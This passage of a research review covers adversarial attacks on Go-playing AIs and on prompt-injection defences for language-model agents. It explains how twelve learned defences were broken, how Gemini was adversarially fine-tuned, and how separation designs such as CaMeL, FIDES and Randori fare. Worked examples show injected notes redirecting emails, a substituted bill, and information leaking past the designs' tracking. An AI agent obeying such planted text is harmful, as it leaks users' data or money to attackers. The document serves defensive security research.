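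Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer vision transformer entirely by self-play. It reached a strong professional level and won two of three games against professionals. Without further training, the original ring opponent won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training, the opponent won 78% at 65,536 visits. It also beat a convolutional network they had trained for comparison, so its exploit was not specific to transformers.

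Distance across the board does not seem to be the main problem either, because the transformer misjudged a ring on a board of only 11 × 11 points. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause, but do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers has given a more encouraging result. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the measured probability of a successful ring attack was 23.91% against this network, compared with 70.44% against a purely convolutional one. Both networks learned from the same collection of human games, so the architecture probably explains the difference. However, the test used 24 existing games from Wang and colleagues' attack. KataGo's training on hand-built positions also worked well against the original opponent,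 and failed only when somebody trained a new one.

### Self-play and rare positions

Convolution appears to be ruled out, so Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only copies of itself is under little pressure to explore, and may settle on a way of judging groups that fails when the stones form a ring. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary for general readers, leaves open the possibility that the strategic dynamics of Go are also a cause.

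Tseng and colleagues think that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a program fully, since any fixed attack is easy to defend against. They call for faster ways of generating varied opponents. They also suggest training with a population of different strategies, or updating the program while attackers are still learning to exploit it.

A KataGo developer replied in the comments on *Beyond the Board* that the particular ring an opponent uses matters little. Rings can differ in size, in the groups inside and around them, and in how many empty points each group has left, so the number of combinations is enormous. Self-play covers ordinary fights between large groups reasonably well but rarely produces rings, and what the network learns from those fights does not carry over to rings well enough. An opponent finds one or two flaws more or less arbitrarily and then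 stops looking. If this is right, nine rounds of retraining could remove only a small share of the flaws.

The developer considers the gift attack a separate problem, a blind spot only two or three moves deep. The rule against repeating a position almost never affects which move is right, and the network's predictions for these positions did not change when the developer changed the rule. A short search can find such a mistake, so this attack loses effectiveness faster than the ring attacks as KataGo searches more.

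Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024, so their figures may not hold for those networks. Research on other games has since found similar weaknesses. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that card-game agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The comparison rests on one training run per agent but, like the Go results, it shows that playing strength is a poor guide to exploitability.

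Population training also has some support. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained opponents against fixed agents in a two-player fighting game, and these opponents won over 90% of the time against agents that had learned independently. Training against a population of strategies helped make agents more robust, but human players could still beat the trained agents fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and timing their low kicks.

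## Learned defences and separation by design in language models

Attackers can write anything to misdirect a language-model assistant, whereas KataGo's opponents could only place a stone or pass. Developers mostly responded with the kind of repair that failed in Go, collecting known attacks and training or filtering against them. In 2025, researchers from several laboratories overcame twelve such defences. Systems that limit what a misled model can do have held up much better. However, their strictest form completed only a little over half as many tasks in independent tests, and false information can still mislead them.

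### Attacks written in plain text

A language model receives its user's request and the material it looks up as one stream of text. Prompt injection works because current models do not reliably separate the instructions they should follow from the data they should only read. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* calls an injection indirect when it arrives in material the model looks up, such as an email. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get harmful material from the model.

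Defences for images start from a perturbation budget, which makes sense because a change of 8/255 per pixel leaves the content of a picture the same. Text has no comparable measure. Changing "pay Jan" to "pay Dan" alters one letter and sends the money to someone else, while a complete rewrite of a sentence can preserve its meaning. In prompt injection, the attacker also usually writes a whole email or web page instead of altering an existing one, so no norm ball (the set of inputs within a fixed distance of an original) describes what the attacker may do. The threat model therefore has to state which sources the attacker can write to, such as incoming emails or public websites.

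### Four kinds of learned defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. The defences work in four ways.

- Warning prompts tell the model which text to trust, or repeat the user's request after the outside material.
- Fine-tuning on collected attacks gives the model further training on examples of attacks, so that it learns to resist them.
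- Detectors are separate classifiers that read what goes into or comes out of the model and block anything suspicious.
- Hidden checks rely on something the attacker presumably does not know. One asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspect text. If the model fails, the text has probably redirected it. Another runs the agent again with a different request and looks for actions that appear in both runs, since those probably came from the outside material.

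Nasr and colleagues overcame all twelve defences, most with success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who collectively succeeded on every one of a selected set of cases, compared with 69% for an automated search. The success rates for different defences are not comparable, because each test followed the original paper's set-up. Nasr and colleagues chose the defences for variety, so the study does not measure how often such defences fail in general.

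Nasr and colleagues argue that fine-tuning failed because training on a fixed set of attacks is not robust optimisation. They write that meaningful robustness has come only from training on new attacks computed as the model changes, as in adversarial training for images, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

Doing this for text takes far more computation. One well-known automated attack uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise a passage of only 20 tokens (words or parts of words), whereas Mądry and colleagues needed seven gradient steps per CIFAR-10 image. A worst-case objective is also not enough by itself. Nasr and colleagues got past the secret-word check even though its detector had been fine-tuned with a minimax objective.

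### What adversarial fine-tuning gained for Gemini

Google DeepMind's researchers fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 to make it more resistant to prompt injection. They wrote varied conversations in which an assistant used tools and had access to invented private information. They ran automated attacks to find injections that worked, and trained the model on responses that ignored the injection and completed the user's task. They also used reinforcement learning.

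The researchers tested the fine-tuned model with three automated attacks that tried to make the assistant reveal a passport number through an email or a calendar entry. The fine-tuning data had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. In their table, the average attack success rate fell from 89% for Gemini 2.0 to 42% for Gemini 2.5, a drop of 47 percentage points that they report as a reduction of about 47%.

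The gain was smaller against the strongest of the three attacks, which is the one an attacker would choose. That attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6% with the email tool, but only from 100% to 94.6% with the calendar tool. Gemini 2.5 was also more capable overall, which may have made it more vulnerable, since the researchers found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack.

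On 1,799 prompts built from stored attacks on Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The researchers acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the adaptive tests.

Unlike adversarial training for images, the fine-tuning apparently caused no noticeable loss in Gemini's general ability. The researchers' evidence is that the model matched other leading models on a public leaderboard. A comparison with the same model trained without the attacks would be stronger evidence.

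### One model plans and another reads

The alternative, separation by design, starts from the assumption that an injection will sometimes fool the model. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, which gives planning and reading to separate language models. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and others proposed CaMeL, which develops this pattern into a complete system. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

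1. A planning model receives the user's request and a list of tools, and writes a short program. It never sees an email, document or web page.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When a line needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a name or a date.
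4. The interpreter tags every value with its origin and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that inspects the tags and allows or blocks the call.

Suppose a user writes, "Send the budget file to Ana. Her address is in the meeting notes." The planning model might produce this program:

```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_reader(notes, "What is Ana's email address?")
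budget  = read_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

Suppose an attacker who can edit the meeting notes adds an instruction to email him the user's whole inbox. This may fool the quarantined model, but the program has no line that opens the inbox, and the quarantined model cannot add one. It can at most return the wrong text as Ana's address.

The attacker then replaces Ana's address in the notes with his own. The fixed program still sends him the file, because its last line uses whatever address the notes contain. The tags can prevent this. If only Ana and Ben may read the budget, a policy can forbid sending it to anyone else, and the interpreter blocks the email.

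If the attacker puts Ben's address in the notes instead, that policy allows the email and Ben gets a file meant for Ana. A stricter policy that accepted only addresses the user typed would stop the substitution, but the assistant could no longer complete the request, since the user left the address in the notes.

### What the fixed plan leaves open

Separation guarantees what Foerster and colleagues call control flow integrity, which means that only the planning model determines which tools the program may call, in what order and under what conditions. An attacker cannot add a call with any wording, and no learned defence offers a guarantee that covers every possible attack text. The guarantee applies only to control flow, just as a certificate for an image classifier applies only to the property it certifies.

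An attacker can still influence the values that the program uses. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example without tags where an injection makes the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply that the program then sends. It also finds that tags that follow data but ignore decisions fail for some programs. For example, a program that sends "yes" or "no" depending on a private note reveals something about the note without copying any of it.

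The planning model can also write a plan that removes the protection it is supposed to provide. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL on a task that asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policies switched off, the planning model sometimes wrote a loop that turned each instruction in the file into a tool call, so whoever wrote the file controlled the agent.

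Some requests cannot be planned safely in advance. If a user says, "Do today's tasks from my to-do list," the tools needed depend on the list, which the planning model has not yet seen. Separation also does not protect against false information, so an assistant that summarises fake hotel reviews will produce a misleading summary even if it follows its plan perfectly.

### Who writes the policies, and what they cost

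Foerster and colleagues point out that an expert has to write the policies by hand, and that no method derives them automatically. People also differ in what they are willing to share, and most users cannot judge the risks of a rule.

One payment rule in CaMeL allows a transfer only if the recipient's details come from the user alone and the recipient may see all the details of the payment. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that this rule is both too strict and too lenient. It blocks a request to pay a bill that arrived by email, because the account details are in the email. But if a user asks the assistant to pay Joe back for flowers and the assistant looks up the price online, a planted instruction could raise the amount, because the rule doesn't check where the amount came from.

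Five of CaMeL's ten designers also worked on the study that broke the twelve learned defences, so independent tests are especially useful. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents simulated tools and plants injections in the data they read. They ran every combination of the banking part's 16 tasks and nine attacks three times. The table also includes their own agent, Randori. CaMeL's totals differ because some of its runs under attack did not finish.

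| System | Language model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

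The policies stopped the last few attacks but also prevented CaMeL from completing nearly half of the tasks it had been completing. These figures are rough because they come from only 16 different tasks, but a test on AgentDojo's office-chat tasks found a similar drop. A system called TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 tasks without policies and 8 with them, and CaMeL completed 7 with them.

These numbers may understate how much the policies add to the fixed plan. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call or file that the user's task would never require, so the plan alone normally defeats it. But Xiang and colleagues note that AgentDojo and similar benchmarks use only fixed attacks, which made many learned defences look far better than they were. An attacker who studied the plans might succeed much more often with the policies off. With the policies on, the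 result depends less on the choice of attacks, because a correctly enforced policy applies to all of them.

### Tracking information flow

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, makes the plan less rigid by letting the planning model choose one step at a time (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). Every piece of data has two labels, one for who may read it and one for whether its source is trustworthy. When the system combines data, it also combines the labels. For example, if Ana and Ben may read one document and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. If either document is untrustworthy, so is the summary.

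*SPA* (2026) explains that FIDES keeps one label for everything the planning model has seen so far, whereas CaMeL attaches information to each value. In FIDES, one untrusted email would therefore make the whole conversation untrusted, and the policy might then forbid every important action. To avoid this, FIDES can store the email in a variable, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading it. If the planning model needs a fact from the email, a quarantined model extracts it in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A yes or no cannot contain an instruction, but it may be wrong.

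FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it used suitable policies, but without them attacks succeeded against every planner that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES. With policies on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, a model trained to reason at length. With policies off, hiding data reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%.

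Policies can also be more permissive about what an agent reads. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one that lets an agent read any file and blocks outgoing email only after the agent has seen both untrusted text and sensitive data.

### Errors in the tracking, and a version with a proof

The guarantee depends on the interpreter tracking every route by which information can travel, and Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some. If a program inserts an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, the interpreter treats the result as trusted. It can also miss information revealed by lines that do not run. For example, a program can set a public variable to "rich" and change it to "poor" only if a secret balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never happens and, with a suitable arrangement of steps, the interpreter never marks the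 variable as secret. The program can then send the variable to anyone, revealing that the balance is high.

CaMeL also asks for a new plan when one fails, using code that runs outside the interpreter. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal more. An attacker can exploit these faults only if the plans have the right structure, and the attacker does not write the plans. But the faults show that CaMeL's design has a clear principle without a proof that the program enforces it, and its designers acknowledge that this proof is missing.

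Garby and colleagues closed the gap with a small programming language for agents and a machine-checked proof that its interpreter satisfies a form of noninterference. Roughly, this means that changing the untrusted data cannot change any result that is supposed to depend only on trusted data, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The proof covers every program in the language, including those a model writes while the agent is running.

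Their agent, Randori, tests its plan on simulated tools so that it can correct mistakes before it touches real data. The planning model may also endorse an untrusted value in advance, which lets the program use that value in a protected action. With MiMo-v2.5, endorsement raised the number of completed tasks from 26 to 31 out of 48. But the theorem's guarantee does not cover actions that depend on an endorsed value.

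Only two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded, counting runs with a third language model, and both were on the same task. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement the interpreter blocks this payment, but it also blocks legitimate ones, because no rule about where data came from can separate a real bill from a false one in the same file. CaMeL's designers had run into the same case in their own evaluation and placed it outside their threat model.

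### Agents that use a screen

Separation is harder when an agent works by looking at a screen and clicking. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents by making the planning model write out in advance what to do in each situation it can predict, such as a cookie-consent pop-up. Plans averaged 41 tool calls and nearly as many branches, compared with about five tool calls on AgentDojo. About half of a plan's steps were fallbacks that a given run never used.

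They report that the system kept up to 57% of the performance of a leading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and improved that of a small open model by up to 19%. Both figures count success within several attempts by the protected agent. Of the 109 tasks that Claude evidently solved without protection, the protected version solved 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five. The small model solved about 60 of 339 tasks without protection. With protection, it solved 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected one. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it calls the planning model at every step.

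The branches also create a new vulnerability, because a misleading picture on a web page can make the agent take a branch that the planning model wrote for a different situation. Policies do little to prevent this, since a click at a given point on the screen has no fixed meaning that a rule could check. Foerster and colleagues added two learned checks that compare different views of the same page, but defeated both with their own attacks.

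### Whether anyone can fully solve it

Google DeepMind's researchers wrote in 2025 that academics generally agree that training alone cannot fully solve the problem. They consider adversarial training necessary, but suggest combining it with a system like CaMeL. Google trained Gemini on the attack examples and uses further safeguards around the deployed model. Microsoft's researchers think learned defences are not enough for critical uses in business, banking and medicine, which need guarantees that do not depend on how a model behaves. CaMeL and FIDES are available as research code.

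Xiang and colleagues concede that a general-purpose agent cannot be perfectly secure. Such an agent has to change its plans in response to outside information, which gives an attacker a way to try to change them too. If a web service has moved to a new address, an agent with a fixed plan may keep failing at the same step, and nobody can write a complete plan for fixing a program before seeing the error messages. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this kind of replanning, so the benchmark understates the drawbacks of a fixed plan.

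They would use a learned model to check whether a proposed change serves the user's request, but give it only a short, structured description of the change and never the raw text. They aim to make low-effort attacks unlikely to succeed, so that attackers have to put in more work. If the user's wishes are unclear, the system would ask the user. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests for approval tire people, who may then approve things they should not.

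The best evidence for combining learned defences comes from the Gemini tests. In the calendar test, a prompt warning the model not to reveal private information reduced the strongest attack's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0. On Gemini 2.5, the same warning reduced it from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning may also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to, and the researchers suspect that it works better in their simple test than it would against more complicated attacks. At a 6.2% success rate, a malicious message sent to 1,000 users in similar circumstances would still succeed about 62 times.

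Nasr and colleagues also see some value in detectors, which are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks. A learned defence can catch attacks that separation allows through. In the case of the replaced bill, the system followed the plan exactly and the user had asked for the payment, so only a person or a model that read the bill could have noticed the problem.
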